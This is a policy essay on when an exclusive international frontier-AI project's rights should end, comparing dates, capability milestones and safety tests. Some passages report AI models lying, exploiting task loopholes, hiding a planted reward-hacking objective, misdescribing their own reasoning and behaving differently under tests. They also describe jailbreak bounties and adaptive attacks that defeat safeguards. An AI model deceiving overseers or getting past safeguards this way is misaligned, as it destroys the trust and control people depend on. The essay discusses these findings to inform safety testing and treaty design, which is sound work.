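The length of the tasks that AI can complete is easier for a politician to understand. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, times skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) found that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019. A treaty could set its trigger at, say, tasks that take a skilled person a month.

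But this measurement, too, is running short of tasks that are hard enough. In February 2026 METR put Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 14.5 hours, with a margin of error from 6 to 98 hours because few of its tasks were long enough to be too hard for the model. That range spans four doublings, or more than two years of progress at the long-run rate. Leading models have improved since and now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The timing of the trigger also depends on the required success rate. METR found that the tasks models complete 80 percent of the time are about a fifth as long as those they complete half the time, so requiring 80 percent would delay the trigger by about 16 months.

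Task length also seems to depend on compute. Under one model, in which both have grown at steady rates, halving the growth of training compute would halve the growth of task length. An exclusive project that increased its training compute more slowly would therefore delay both a task-length trigger and a compute trigger.

### Definitions of AGI

A treaty could name AGI as the trigger instead of a numerical threshold and let a panel of experts decide when it has arrived. The panel can disregard a benchmark that is no longer informative and consider whether AI is actually doing the work. It would still need a definition of AGI, and current definitions differ considerably.

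- **MacAskill's draft treaty.** AGI can do essentially all economically useful tasks that people can do, more cheaply than the relevant people at any level of expertise. He notes that this is a much higher bar than some others use. Read literally, it includes nursing and plumbing, so it would have to wait for good robots.
- **OpenAI's charter.** AGI means highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The word "most" would let the trigger come while people still did a large part of the world's work better than machines.
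- **Scher and colleagues.** AGI performs at human level in all cognitive domains. Cost and manual work do not matter.

Small differences in a milestone's wording can move its expected date by decades. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace and colleagues asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and asked others the same question about every occupation. The combined forecasts gave an even chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations. An occupation consists of tasks, so the two dates should be close together. Both forecasts predate the progress of the last three years and may be much too late, but that does not explain the 69-year gap between them.

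The automation of AI research would probably be an earlier trigger. Scher and colleagues cite median forecasts for it of 2028 to 2033, 14 to 19 years before the survey's date for all tasks. The gap could be far smaller if automated research speeds up everything else. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models the path from an AI that automates coding to one that outperforms top experts as taking about 18 months at full speed. The choice of definition therefore matters most if progress is gradual, because explosive progress would lead AI to meet all the definitions that concern mental work at nearly the same time.

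A panel could not directly test whether an AI meets some definitions. The treaty by Scher and colleagues, for example, defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. A panel could not wait for a demonstration, so it would have to infer that ability from lesser ones.

MacAskill's draft assigns the decision on AGI to an expert committee "if necessary", but does not specify who appoints the committee or what evidence it may demand. Forethought's text also omits the appointment from its list of major decisions, so the United States could apparently choose the experts alone. OpenAI and Microsoft faced similar questions when they made AGI a trigger in their contract.

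### Opening the field at the most dangerous moment

Even if capability were measured perfectly, the right might end at a bad time. In the model of the path from automated coding to top-expert ability, better AI speeds up the research that produces the next AI. By the end, research goes ten times as fast as at the start for the same compute. The first half of the path takes about 15 months and the second about three. If the right ended at the halfway point, governments would have about three months to adapt to open competition before AI outperformed the best human experts. Companies that already had large data centres could start competing immediately, but others would be too late because the largest data centres take about two years to build.

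These figures assume that developers go at full speed and that compute doubles every six months. A main reason for creating an exclusive project is the hope that it would go more slowly. But once a trigger opens the field to other developers, the project has much less reason to hold back, so the trigger also makes the model's fast scenario more likely.

The best reply is that a capability trigger should start a review and leave the right in force meanwhile. MacAskill's draft does something like this by giving the parties up to five years after AGI to agree on definitive arrangements. In the fast scenario, however, five years is a very long time, and the project would be well past AGI while the parties were still negotiating. It would be better to start the review at an earlier milestone, such as the automation of coding, which comes about 18 months before top-expert ability in the same model.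 Even that might leave little time to negotiate, as happened with the successor to START.

The trigger for a review can also be much less accurate than the trigger for an automatic expiry. If a benchmark saturates two years before AI has the ability it was supposed to represent, a treaty that releases everyone at that point has failed. If the treaty only requires a conference, diplomats lose some time, but the parties can agree on a better test and meet again. Drafters could even use several rough indicators, such as a compute total, a task length and a panel's opinion, and require a review whenever any one of them is met.

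If the parties to a review cannot agree, the treaty's default determines whether the exclusive right ends. If the right continues by default, the members that profit from it can keep it by letting the talks fail. If it lapses by default, a failed conference allows others to develop frontier AI just when the founders had most wanted to prevent that.

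## The case for ending exclusivity only when safety is shown

Under a safety condition, the exclusive right continues until someone shows that others can develop frontier AI safely. If the parties cannot agree on the evidence, the restrictions stay in force.

Governments would bar everyone except the holder of the exclusive right from developing frontier AI because open development is dangerous, so they have a reason to keep the bar only while that danger lasts. Dates and capability milestones are only loosely connected to the danger. A date can arrive while alignment is unsolved, and a rise in capability usually increases the danger. A safety condition can also end a monopoly early. If researchers solved the relevant problems in three years, a 20-year term would needlessly exclude competitors for another 17.

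The condition also places the burden of proof on those who want to go ahead, as regulators do with new medicines and nuclear reactors. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* argues that even a 10 percent chance of human extinction would be intolerable, because governments take strict precautions against risks that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people. Experts dispute the 10 percent figure, but the argument would hold at a much lower one, since even a 0.1 percent chance would mean about eight million expected deaths.

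### MIRI's draft agreement

That work, which MIRI published in November 2025, contains the most detailed treaty built on this reasoning. Signatories would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and monitor those between 10^22 and 10^24, aiming to stop before AI can automate AI research. Under Article XV, the agreement would last indefinitely.

Scher and colleagues suggest that world leaders might want answers to unemployment, concentrated power and geopolitical instability before they relax the restrictions, in addition to the record of solved alignment problems, the expert consensus and the controls on misuse. But these conditions come from the essay that introduces the treaty, and Article XV mentions none of them. Under Article XIV, amendments take effect by consensus of an Executive Council, whose first members would be the United States and China. The Council must invite all the parties to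 a review conference every three years, but only the Council decides on amendments. The restrictions therefore legally end when the Council's members consent, and the safety conditions are advice to them.

A country that left the treaty would still face restrictions. A state could withdraw if extraordinary events had put its supreme interests at risk, but it would have to give 12 months' notice, compared with 90 days under the Chemical Weapons Convention. During that year it would hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. If it later tried to build superintelligence, the remaining members could sabotage or bomb its data centres. These terms are unusually harsh, but treaties of unlimited duration have collapsed before.

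Scher and colleagues want governments to prepare for a halt that could last decades, because nobody knows how hard alignment is. Developers have not yet solved easier problems. Users can still trick models into giving forbidden answers, and models sometimes lie or exploit loopholes in their tasks. A five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially, but it might also be too short. Governments can shorten a long halt if alignment turns out to be easy, but if they planned for five years and needed ten, they would have to win an extension from companies that had spent that time getting ready to restart.

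They also doubt that AI could shorten the wait by doing the alignment research, as Kokotajlo hopes it will. Early systems may be too weak to solve the problem, and stronger ones would be more dangerous to build. Researchers would also need to trust or control these systems before solving alignment.

This reasoning does not fully apply to an exclusive right, because MIRI's treaty would stop everyone, while an exclusive project would keep building. If nobody can align superintelligence, it is dangerous no matter who builds it, and barring competitors does not protect anyone from the project itself. A treaty that grants exclusivity therefore needs one safety condition for letting the project build more powerful systems and a second for letting others follow, which should cover misuse and careless competitors.

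### The superintelligence statement and the Sanders-Casar bill

In October 2025, researchers and public figures signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, and tens of thousands of others eventually joined them. Scher and colleagues quote its two conditions for lifting the ban: "broad scientific consensus" that developers would proceed "safely and controllably", and "strong public buy-in". The statement does not specify how to measure either condition.

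Public buy-in is a different kind of condition because voters cannot establish that a system is safe. It gives the people who would bear the risk a say even after scientists are satisfied. In a poll of 2,000 American adults that the Future of Life Institute published with the statement, 64 percent wanted no superhuman AI until it was proven safe and controllable, or wanted none ever. For an exclusive project, the drafters would also have to decide which countries' publics must agree. People in excluded countries would share the risks of opening the field and would lose the most if it stayed closed.

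In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress, where it is unlikely to pass, according to Cappelletti (2026) in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. The bill combines a temporary pause with a permanent ban. Stan (2026) reports in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that the pause covers systems trained with 10^25 or more operations. It would begin immediately and end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had a full staff and clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI.

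The permanent ban covers superintelligence. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary Sanders and Casar released before introducing the bill, gives an end condition for the pause but none for the ban. Congress could repeal the ban, as it can any statute, but the summary names no finding, such as scientific consensus, as grounds for lifting it. Sanders's March 2026 bill to stop the construction of AI data centres was more explicit about how its moratorium would end. The moratorium would continue until Congress passed a comprehensive AI law that expressly ended it, according to the text quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*.

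Under the Sanders-Casar bill, neither ending depends directly on a demonstration of safety. A department can hire its staff and write its rules while alignment is unsolved. Officials judge safety later, when they examine each company's plans and systems.

The bill also bans any system that shows one of six "precursor" traits. One is the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. Others, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), include the ability to deceive people, help design weapons of mass destruction or modify its own functions. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) points out that the sponsors describe today's models as able to automate research and hack into computers, so the bill would seem to outlaw systems already in use. Because the bill bans systems for what they can do,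 it leaves little room for a proof of safety. A company that could show its research system was perfectly obedient would still be breaking the law, and the obvious way to comply would be to make the system less capable.

In the November interview that Reason cites, Casar described a narrower bill that would stop AI from building better AI "until we have better control on the situation". This safety condition is vague. More definite tests include expert consensus, mathematical guarantees, resistance to paid attackers and a full explanation of how a model works.

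### Expert consensus

A treaty could require, for example, that nine in ten AI researchers put the chance of catastrophe from open development below 1 percent. Researchers were far from that level of agreement in the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, in which 38 percent gave at least a 10 percent chance that AI that outperforms people at every task would lead to an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction. Three years later there was no sign of agreement, even inside the leading companies. Several of their employees endorsed the Sanders-Casar bill. Cappelletti quotes one of them, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking for himself, who thinks an existential catastrophe is the most likely result of the current path.

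Nobody has ever controlled a superintelligence, so an expert consensus might rest on a shared, untested assumption. This is a good reason to also require a years-long record of success, as MIRI does. But that record would come from weaker systems, so it would not prove that the same methods work on stronger ones.

An exclusive right makes it harder to find independent experts, because most researchers who had seen a frontier system would be employees of the monopoly. A survey of researchers in general would include many who had never seen one.

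### Mathematical guarantees

A proof would depend less on opinion. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe what it would take. Researchers would need a mathematical model of how the AI's actions affect the world, a precise statement of which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a proof others can check. In a simple version, the verifier would have to establish that

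P(the outcome is acceptable | the AI's behaviour, the world model) ≥ 1 − ε,

where ε is the largest risk that governments will tolerate. Hausenloy and colleagues have something like this in mind for their consortium.

Existing proofs about neural networks concern far simpler matters than the safety of frontier models. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross and colleagues (2024) proved minimum accuracy for one-layer networks that pick the largest of a few numbers. They got better proofs when they understood more of how a network worked, so better guarantees may have to wait until researchers can explain more of how models work. Frontier models have many billions of weights, and nobody can define the right answer to most of what people ask of them.

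The shortage of people who can write proofs matters much less than it did, because AI systems settled famous open problems in mathematics in 2026. But mathematicians had already stated those problems exactly. Nobody has written an equally exact definition of harm to humanity, and proving a theorem about a bad definition would not make anyone safer.

A valid proof would also hold only for the world described in the model. If the researchers had overlooked a way of causing a pandemic, for instance, the proof would not cover it. A proof about the project's system would not apply to a competitor's, although a regulator could require each new developer to supply its own proof.

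### Resistance to paid attackers

Miotti's suggestion that defeating a system's safeguards should cost more than $100,000 is much easier to test, because a developer can offer a prize to anyone who succeeds. In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to attack a Claude model protected by filters that screen questions and answers, a method its researchers describe in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). Attackers had to get the model to answer questions about chemical weapons across eight levels. According to Anthropic, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours trying, and four passed every level. One of the four used a universal jailbreak, a single method that defeats the safeguards on every question. Anthropic paid out $55,000.

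Whether the system passed Miotti's test depends on how one counts the cost. At $50 an hour, the whole group's time was worth about $185,000, but the people who succeeded accounted for only a small part of that time. Once someone publishes a universal jailbreak, the next attacker can use it for almost nothing until the developer fixes the flaw. A useful standard would therefore specify the cost of the cheapest attack for someone who has read about all the earlier ones.

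Developers can also be too optimistic about their own defences. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) examined 12 published defences, most of whose developers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the 12. A treaty's test would need attackers who know how the safeguards work and have time to experiment, and the prize would have to be large enough to compete with what a criminal or a hostile state might pay.

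If no one collected such a prize for a year, governments would have good evidence that outsiders could not easily misuse that system through its normal interface. They would know less about what someone could do with stolen weights, since a thief can retrain the model or run it without its filters. They would also know little about how the model behaves when nobody is attacking it, or whether it acts differently when it detects a test.

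### Explaining a model's internal workings

If inspectors had a full explanation of how a model reaches its decisions, they could look for dangerous aims directly instead of inferring them from behaviour. The field that seeks such explanations is called mechanistic interpretability. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic replaced parts of a Claude model with a more readable approximation and traced the steps that led to particular answers. The method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

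In one case, researchers examined how a model added 36 and 59. One set of steps inside the model estimated the answer while another worked out its last digit. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described the school method of adding the units and carrying the one. Inspectors therefore cannot simply rely on a model's own account of its reasoning.

Another approach is to build models that are easier to understand. In *Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits*, Gao and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained small models in which most of the weights were zero, and found compact mechanisms behind simple behaviours. But these models needed roughly 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as ordinary ones of similar ability, so under a compute threshold they would be much less capable than ordinary models.

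Governments may not need a complete explanation if auditors can reliably find the aims that matter. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to exploit flaws in how developers score AI answers and to hide this. They then asked four teams to find out what was wrong. The three teams with access to the weights and training data succeeded, and the fourth, which could only talk to the model, failed.

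A treaty could build a test on this design. An independent body would plant hidden aims in some copies of a frontier model and leave others untouched, and auditors would have to find nearly all the planted aims with few false alarms. This is the most promising of the four tests because it has a clear pass mark and does not require a general definition of harm. Passing it would still be weak evidence about superintelligence, since planted aims may be easier to find than ones that develop by accident, and a much more capable model might hide its aims better. The test also would not rule out dangerous aims among the model's users.

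### If nobody can pass

One objection is that these tests may never be passed. ITIF (2026), a technology policy think tank that opposes the Sanders-Casar bill, argues that more capable AI could accelerate medical research and lower costs for families. If the safety condition is impossible to meet, the public will never get those benefits.

Supporters of the condition can reply that if nobody can make superintelligence safe, nobody should build it. They would also dispute how much the public loses. MIRI's treaty lets people keep using existing models and encourages specialised AI for work such as drug discovery, and Casar says his bill would not pause all AI systems.

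That reply suits a halt better than an exclusive right. A halt that never ends leaves everyone without the technology, but an exclusive right that ends only on a condition nobody can meet gives a few governments permanent power over it.

A strict condition can also be wrong on its own terms, because waiting has risks too. Suppose that opening the field now would carry a 10 percent risk of catastrophe, and that each year of research removes a tenth of whatever risk remains. Suppose also that each year of waiting adds a 0.5 percent chance that a secret project causes the catastrophe instead. Waiting another year is worthwhile only while

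0.1 × r > 0.5 percent,

where r is the remaining risk, so it stops being worthwhile when r falls below 5 percent, after seven years. The remaining risk is then about 4.8 percent, which no sensible safety test would accept, yet further waiting would make matters worse. The numbers are invented, and a lower risk from secret projects would justify a longer wait. But they show that governments should also ask how much safer another year would make them. If research has stalled, the answer may be hardly at all.

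Scher and colleagues accept that leaders may one day have to weigh the danger of a covert project against that of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. Their treaty has no separate procedure for this, so the same Council would have to make the comparison.

### Who can withhold consent

Someone has to decide whether the evidence of safety is good enough, and if that decision requires consensus, every member of the deciding body has a veto. A member could block a well-supported finding of safety to hold back a rival, or withhold consent until it won a concession on trade or territory. Each country that joined MIRI's Executive Council would add another veto.

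Scher and colleagues defend the consensus rule because it protects the treaty from short-term pressure to relax its limits, and they would keep the Council small so that it could still act. The consensus rule is reasonable for a halt. Under their plan, the United States would give up its lead in AI and China would stop its own frontier development, so both would have a strong reason to agree to lift the limits once they believed development was safe.

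Under an exclusive right, a consensus rule would let any one member prolong its own monopoly. The project would also have a reason not to produce good evidence of safety. A drug company pays for trials because it wants approval, but an exclusive project would be paying for research that could end its own privileges. It could keep them without lying to anyone, merely by not doing the research very well.

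The licensing part of the Sanders-Casar bill suggests a remedy. A company that wanted to develop frontier AI could apply for permission and supply the evidence for its own methods and security. The exclusive right would end when the first outsider qualified, so applicants would have a strong reason to produce that evidence. The project would need to share its safety research, and applicants would need some access to advanced models because they would have nothing comparable on which to test their methods. A body with no financial stake would have to judge the applications. Companies would have an incentive to exaggerate how safe they were, but regulators have long experience with that problem.

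### Disagreement about what to show

Even honest judges might read the same evidence differently. Kokotajlo and Scher and colleagues all favour a long halt, but they could disagree about when to end it. Suppose trusted AI systems reported in 2032 that they had solved alignment, and human experts could follow only part of the argument. Kokotajlo's plan relies on such systems to do research, so he might accept their report if he had good grounds to trust them. Scher and colleagues consider relying on automated alignment research an irresponsible gamble, at least given the present state of the field.

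MIRI responds that uncertainty about the difficulty of alignment is itself a reason to prepare for a long wait. That works for disagreements that further research can settle, such as whether auditors can find hidden aims in larger models. It does not help with disagreements about how much risk is acceptable, or about whether evidence from weaker systems can ever justify building a stronger one, because more experiments will not settle them. Negotiators would do better to address those questions before they know which answer favours their own country.

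The treaty's drafters could, for instance, fix the design of the auditing test, the pass mark and the rules for appointing judges at signing, and require a large majority to change them. The excluded states and the governments most worried about opening the field too early could each choose some of the judges. The drafters would almost certainly get some details wrong, because they would be writing a test for systems that do not yet exist. But if they left the standard open, the project's members would choose it when they already knew whether it would end their monopoly.

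## Terms that combine a date with a milestone

Drafters who fix a safety test at signing may find years later that nobody can pass it, or that it was far too easy. They can limit the damage by pairing the test with a date. An earlier-of clause ends the exclusive right at the date or the milestone, whichever comes first. A later-of clause ends it only when both have arrived. If D is the date and M is the day on which the parties accept that the milestone has arrived, the right ends at

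min(D, M) under an earlier-of clause, and
max(D, M) under a later-of clause.

Drafters can add a long-stop date, L, to a later-of clause. The right then ends at min(L, max(D, M)), so it cannot outlast L. Suppose the milestone is proof that open development is safe, D is 2040 and L is 2055:

| Parties accept the proof in | Earlier-of | Later-of | Later-of with long-stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2034 | 2034 | 2040 | 2040 |
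| 2048 | 2040 | 2048 | 2048 |
| Never | 2040 | Never | 2055 |

The earlier-of clause prevents a long overrun because the exclusive right ends on the set date even if the milestone has not been met. But if that date is 2040 and the proof does not come until 2048, outsiders will have had eight years to build frontier AI without the proof.

The later-of clause prevents that early expiry. It also gives some protection against a mistaken finding of safety, since a finding in 2034 would have no effect until 2040, leaving the parties six years to notice the error. If the finding was correct, though, the clause keeps competitors out for six years unnecessarily, and if no proof ever comes, the right never ends. A long-stop date of 2055 prevents this, but the founders may then have to open the field with the problem unsolved.

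The Washington Naval Treaty had a later-of clause, under which it would end when its minimum term expired or two years after a party gave notice, whichever came later. Miotti's proposal has the same form, since he would wait at least 20 years, and longer if researchers had not yet solved the problems.

The choice of clause also affects who can manipulate the term. An outsider can end an earlier-of term early by bringing about the milestone or persuading the judges that it has arrived. Under a later-of clause without a long-stop date, the project can prolong its right indefinitely by slowing its safety research.

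If an exclusive right ends at the earlier of a fixed date and a capability milestone such as AGI, it can end just as the most dangerous systems appear. Choosing the later of the two does not fix this. If the date were 2040 and AGI arrived in 2048, the right would keep competitors out for eight more fairly safe years and then let them in at the most dangerous time.

### A deadline for permanent terms

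Under Forethought's draft treaty for an "Intelsat for AGI", the parties must replace the interim terms with definitive arrangements within five years of the development of AGI or in 2045, whichever is sooner. If AGI arrives in year A, the deadline is

min(A + 5, 2045).

If AGI arrives in 2030, the deadline is 2035, and if it arrives in 2038, the deadline is 2043. If AGI arrives after 2040 or never arrives, the deadline is 2045.

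The later AGI arrives after 2040, the less time the parties have to settle the permanent terms. AGI in 2043 would leave them two years, and AGI in 2046 would come after the deadline. This fits badly with the reason for interim terms, which was that people would design better institutions once they had advanced AI to help them. However, AI that fell short of AGI might still help a good deal.

The start of the five years depends on the definition of AGI. The draft's definition covers manual work and requires AI to be cheaper than people. Forethought's earlier history of Intelsat required only that AI match the most capable people at essentially all economically relevant cognitive tasks, with no condition about cost or manual work. If AI met the earlier definition in 2031 and cheap, capable robots followed in 2037, the deadline would be 2036 under the earlier definition and 2042 under the draft's.

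An expert committee may have to decide when AGI has arrived, and the fixed date limits what anyone could gain by influencing the committee. If AGI arrived in 2030 and the committee never acknowledged it, the deadline would move from 2035 to 2045. Ten years is a long time in AI, but without the fixed date the delay could be indefinite. A dispute over whether AGI arrived in 2041 or 2044 would not affect the deadline.

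The trigger concerns only what AI can do. The draft defines safe AGI as models that developers have tested extensively to minimise the risk of losing control and that cannot help rogue actors carry out catastrophic plans. But this definition describes the project's purpose, and the deadline does not depend on it. The parties could therefore reach 2035 with AGI but without knowing how to make AGI built by others safe.

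The draft also does not specify what happens if the parties miss the deadline. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which Finke quotes, the parties can end any treaty by unanimous consent. If a treaty has no provision for ending or leaving it, a state can leave only if the parties intended to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw. A missed deadline would therefore probably leave the interim terms in force, though a member that wanted to leave could argue that the word "interim" implies such a right.

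That outcome would favour the United States. If definitive arrangements count as an amendment, which needs a supermajority, the United States could use its 52 percent of the votes to veto every proposal and keep day-to-day control of the project.

The original Intelsat dealt with this problem openly in its interim agreement of 1964, which appears in the UK government's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966). The governing committee had to report on permanent arrangements within a year of the first global system coming into operation or by 1 January 1969, whichever came first. The United States then had three months to convene a conference. The parties were to aim for new terms by 1 January 1970, and Article XV kept the interim terms in force until the new ones replaced them.

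This worked, but slowly. The planners had hoped for basic global coverage in late 1967, but the satellites did not achieve it until 1969, so the fixed date determined when the report was due. According to Forethought, the committee delivered it in December 1968 and the conference opened the following February. Governments took until May 1971 to agree on a text and until February 1973 to bring it into force, more than three years after the target. In the meantime the United States kept the majority of votes that the interim terms guaranteed it. If the parties to an AGI treaty took as long to get from the report to a treaty in force, they would need a similar report within about ten months of AGI to meet a five-year deadline.

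The American negotiators had wanted the interim period to last as long as possible, to make the most of their country's technological lead, but they still gave up a great deal when it ended. The new terms ended the American majority and, after a transition lasting until 1979, took management of the system away from Comsat, an American company. All sides had expected the American lead to shrink, which would strengthen Europe's bargaining position. Members could also leave the interim agreement on three months' notice, an option missing from MacAskill's draft.

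Forethought acknowledges that the United States may be less willing to make such a trade over AGI if its dominance is growing. An exclusive project could easily increase that dominance, since half of its computing power would be in the United States. The draft also does not assign anyone to write a report or call a conference, the steps that made the original promise work. Those steps would be easy to add, but it would be harder to give the other members enough bargaining power in 2035 for the conference to matter.

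### A deadline for writing the exit conditions

Finke would postpone a different decision. He imagines that the NATO states and China have agreed to cap training compute, with no exclusive project, and asks what should have to happen before they relax the cap. He judges the possible conditions by four criteria:

- **Accuracy.** The condition should hold only when the risks have really fallen, even if companies or governments try to force or prevent it.
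- **Preservation of sovereignty.** A state that changes its mind about AI should have a way out, because a state that feels trapped is more likely to cheat.
- **Verifiability.** All the signatories should be able to tell whether the condition holds.
- **Precedent.** Similar conditions should have worked in earlier agreements.

He gives accuracy the most weight and precedent the least, on the assumption that governments see AI as about as dangerous as nuclear war seemed in the 1960s. His scores, with the criteria in order of weight, are:

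| Condition for relaxing the cap | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No condition at all | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| Creation of a global AI project | Medium | Low | High | Low |
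| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Leaving the condition for later | N/A | High | N/A | Medium |

"Preparedness" covers both safety research and society's ability to cope with cyberattacks, unemployment and other effects of AI.

Finke recommends the last row, combined with a time limit and a right to withdraw. A new organisation would use the agreement's five-year term to propose exit conditions, which would have to address rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic effects on society. If the signatories could not agree on the conditions by then, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A state could withdraw on four months' notice because of extraordinary events.

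The table gives this recommendation little support because its main element has no score for verifiability or for accuracy, the criterion with the most weight. Leaving out those scores is honest, since nobody can score a condition that does not exist yet, but without them the table cannot show that this option is better than the others. On Finke's own weighting, the best option is progress in preparedness, the only one rated High for accuracy.

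Some of the other scores look generous. He rates the absence of incidents Medium for accuracy, although he concedes that it can be manipulated and that a quiet period under restrictions is weak evidence of what would happen without them.

His argument for waiting is stronger than the table. Nobody can yet specify what counts as adequate preparedness, and he expects that American and Chinese experts would give contradictory answers if surveyed now. Five years under a cap would show how safety research progresses when development is slower, and experts might agree more by then.

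Finke takes the two-stage design from the ozone treaties. A 1985 convention committed states mainly to research, and the Montreal Protocol set binding limits two years later. Finke would instead impose restrictions at once and postpone the exit conditions. Under either design, a failure to agree leaves everyone unrestricted. A government that expects to win an open race could get one by rejecting every draft for five years, and the agreement would then have worked as a fixed time limit.

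He wants the signatories to approve the conditions themselves because some will be more worried about AI than others, and a new organisation acting alone might be too lax or too strict. He suggests that a chosen group of signatories could decide if unanimity looks unlikely. He does not say what happens if they can agree neither to extend the agreement nor to end it, though a five-year term presumably lapses.

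The four months' notice is based on a scenario in which a country outside the agreement has acquired enough chips for a training run at the limit and is starting to build a data centre. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so a signatory that gave notice on the first day would be free to respond just as the centre opened. If the signatory noticed the construction late, the centre would open before it was free to respond. Four months is also fairly short for a treaty notice period, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements that Finke cites.

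A short notice period is riskier for an exclusive project. If the United States left MacAskill's project, the other members could not replace the American data centres in four months, and by then they would have given up their own frontier programmes. Finke himself would drop the withdrawal clause if no outsider could realistically build frontier AI.

An exclusive project appears in his table only as a reason to relax a cap. He expects that states that created one would still have to decide when to restrict it further and when to stop, though in much better circumstances. His recommendation could serve as the first stage of such a project's term, but the new organisation would then need members from the excluded countries, because otherwise the holders of the monopoly would write the conditions for ending it.

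### Eight years or a finding by inspectors

None of the treaties in Finke's survey includes a test that would end the treaty once it had achieved its purpose. The 2015 Iran nuclear deal, which he does not cover, had something close to one. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme, and China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States and the EU agreed to lift sanctions in stages. The EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS, publishes the timetable as *Annex V*.

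The first relief from sanctions had no set date and would come once inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) verified that Iran had taken a long list of steps. The next stage, Transition Day, would come eight years after the deal took effect or when the IAEA reported that all nuclear material in Iran remained in peaceful activities, whichever was earlier. The EU would then lift further sanctions, the American government would seek to have its sanctions laws repealed or changed, and Iran would seek to ratify an agreement on wider inspections. After ten years, the UN Security Council's remaining restrictions would end, provided that its earlier sanctions had not returned.

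The inspectors did not report such a finding in time, so Transition Day fell on the fixed date, 18 October 2023. By then the United States had left the deal, in 2018, Iran had been exceeding its limits since 2019, and Iran's stock of enriched uranium was more than 18 times the permitted amount. France, Germany and the United Kingdom announced in the UK government's *E3 statement ahead of Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action Transition Day* (2023) that they would keep their nuclear-related measures and their arms and missile embargoes, which they said the deal allowed. Lifting these measures required the three governments to act, so the arrival of the date did not end them.

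The UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231*, which endorsed the deal, set all its own provisions to end automatically on the ten-year date, 18 October 2025. But it also contained a procedure known as snapback. Once a party to the deal complained of a serious breach, the old sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them off. Only Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia voted to keep them off, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*.

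The three European governments started this procedure on 28 August 2025, and the sanctions returned on 27 September, three weeks before the resolution was due to end. The German Foreign Office's *E3 joint statement on Iran* (2025) calls snapback a last resort, and says Iran did not take up an offer to extend the deadline once if it held talks with the United States, complied with its inspection duties and acted on its uranium. If the three had waited until late October, they would have lost the power to restore the sanctions. Iran had already been in breach for six years, so the approaching date probably helps to explain the timing.

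The parties still disagree about whether the resolution expired. Iran, Russia and China wrote to the UN saying that it had expired and that states no longer had to obey the old sanctions, Power Technology reported. Arab News' *UN sanctions loom over US-Iran peace deal* (2026) reports that the Security Council was still deeply divided in June 2026, when the United States and Iran ended more than three months of war and opened 60 days of talks.

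A similar dispute over an exclusive right could be more dangerous. If half the parties thought the right had lapsed while the other half still enforced it, some developers would start large training runs that other governments considered illegal. A snapback power would also be less useful here than for sanctions, because governments could stop new training runs but not recall published weights. If the power had an expiry date, the project's members might use it as a precaution shortly before they lost it.

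An earlier-of clause has one advantage for an exclusive right that it lacked in Iran's case. Iran was under the restrictions and also controlled the evidence, and a fixed date can free such a country even if it keeps inspectors out. Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, reported that in November 2026 inspectors had still not returned to the nuclear sites that the United States and Israel bombed in June 2025. An exclusive project would also control most of the evidence, but it would want the restrictions on outsiders to continue. A fixed date would therefore protect outsiders if the project withheld proof of safety.

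### Fourfold growth or six months

Drafters can also use an earlier-of clause to set when a risk must be reassessed. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) required a full assessment of a model for dangerous abilities at the earlier of two triggers. One was a fourfold rise, since the last fully assessed model, in "effective compute", which accounts for better algorithms as well as FLOP. The other was six months of accumulated improvements in fine-tuning and other ways of getting more out of a model, which Anthropic counted in calendar time because it had no metric for their effect.

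At a normal pace, the two triggers would come at about the same time. If training compute grows fivefold a year and methods improve threefold, effective compute grows fifteenfold a year and quadruples in about six months. If methods improve tenfold a year instead, effective compute quadruples in just over four months. The calendar trigger covered improvements that nobody could measure, and the compute trigger brought the assessment forward if progress sped up.

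The policy also required Anthropic to treat a model as having crossed a danger threshold if it could not show that the model was far enough below it. A treaty could likewise set a default for a missed deadline, by stating whether the parties would rather risk ending the exclusive right too early or too late.

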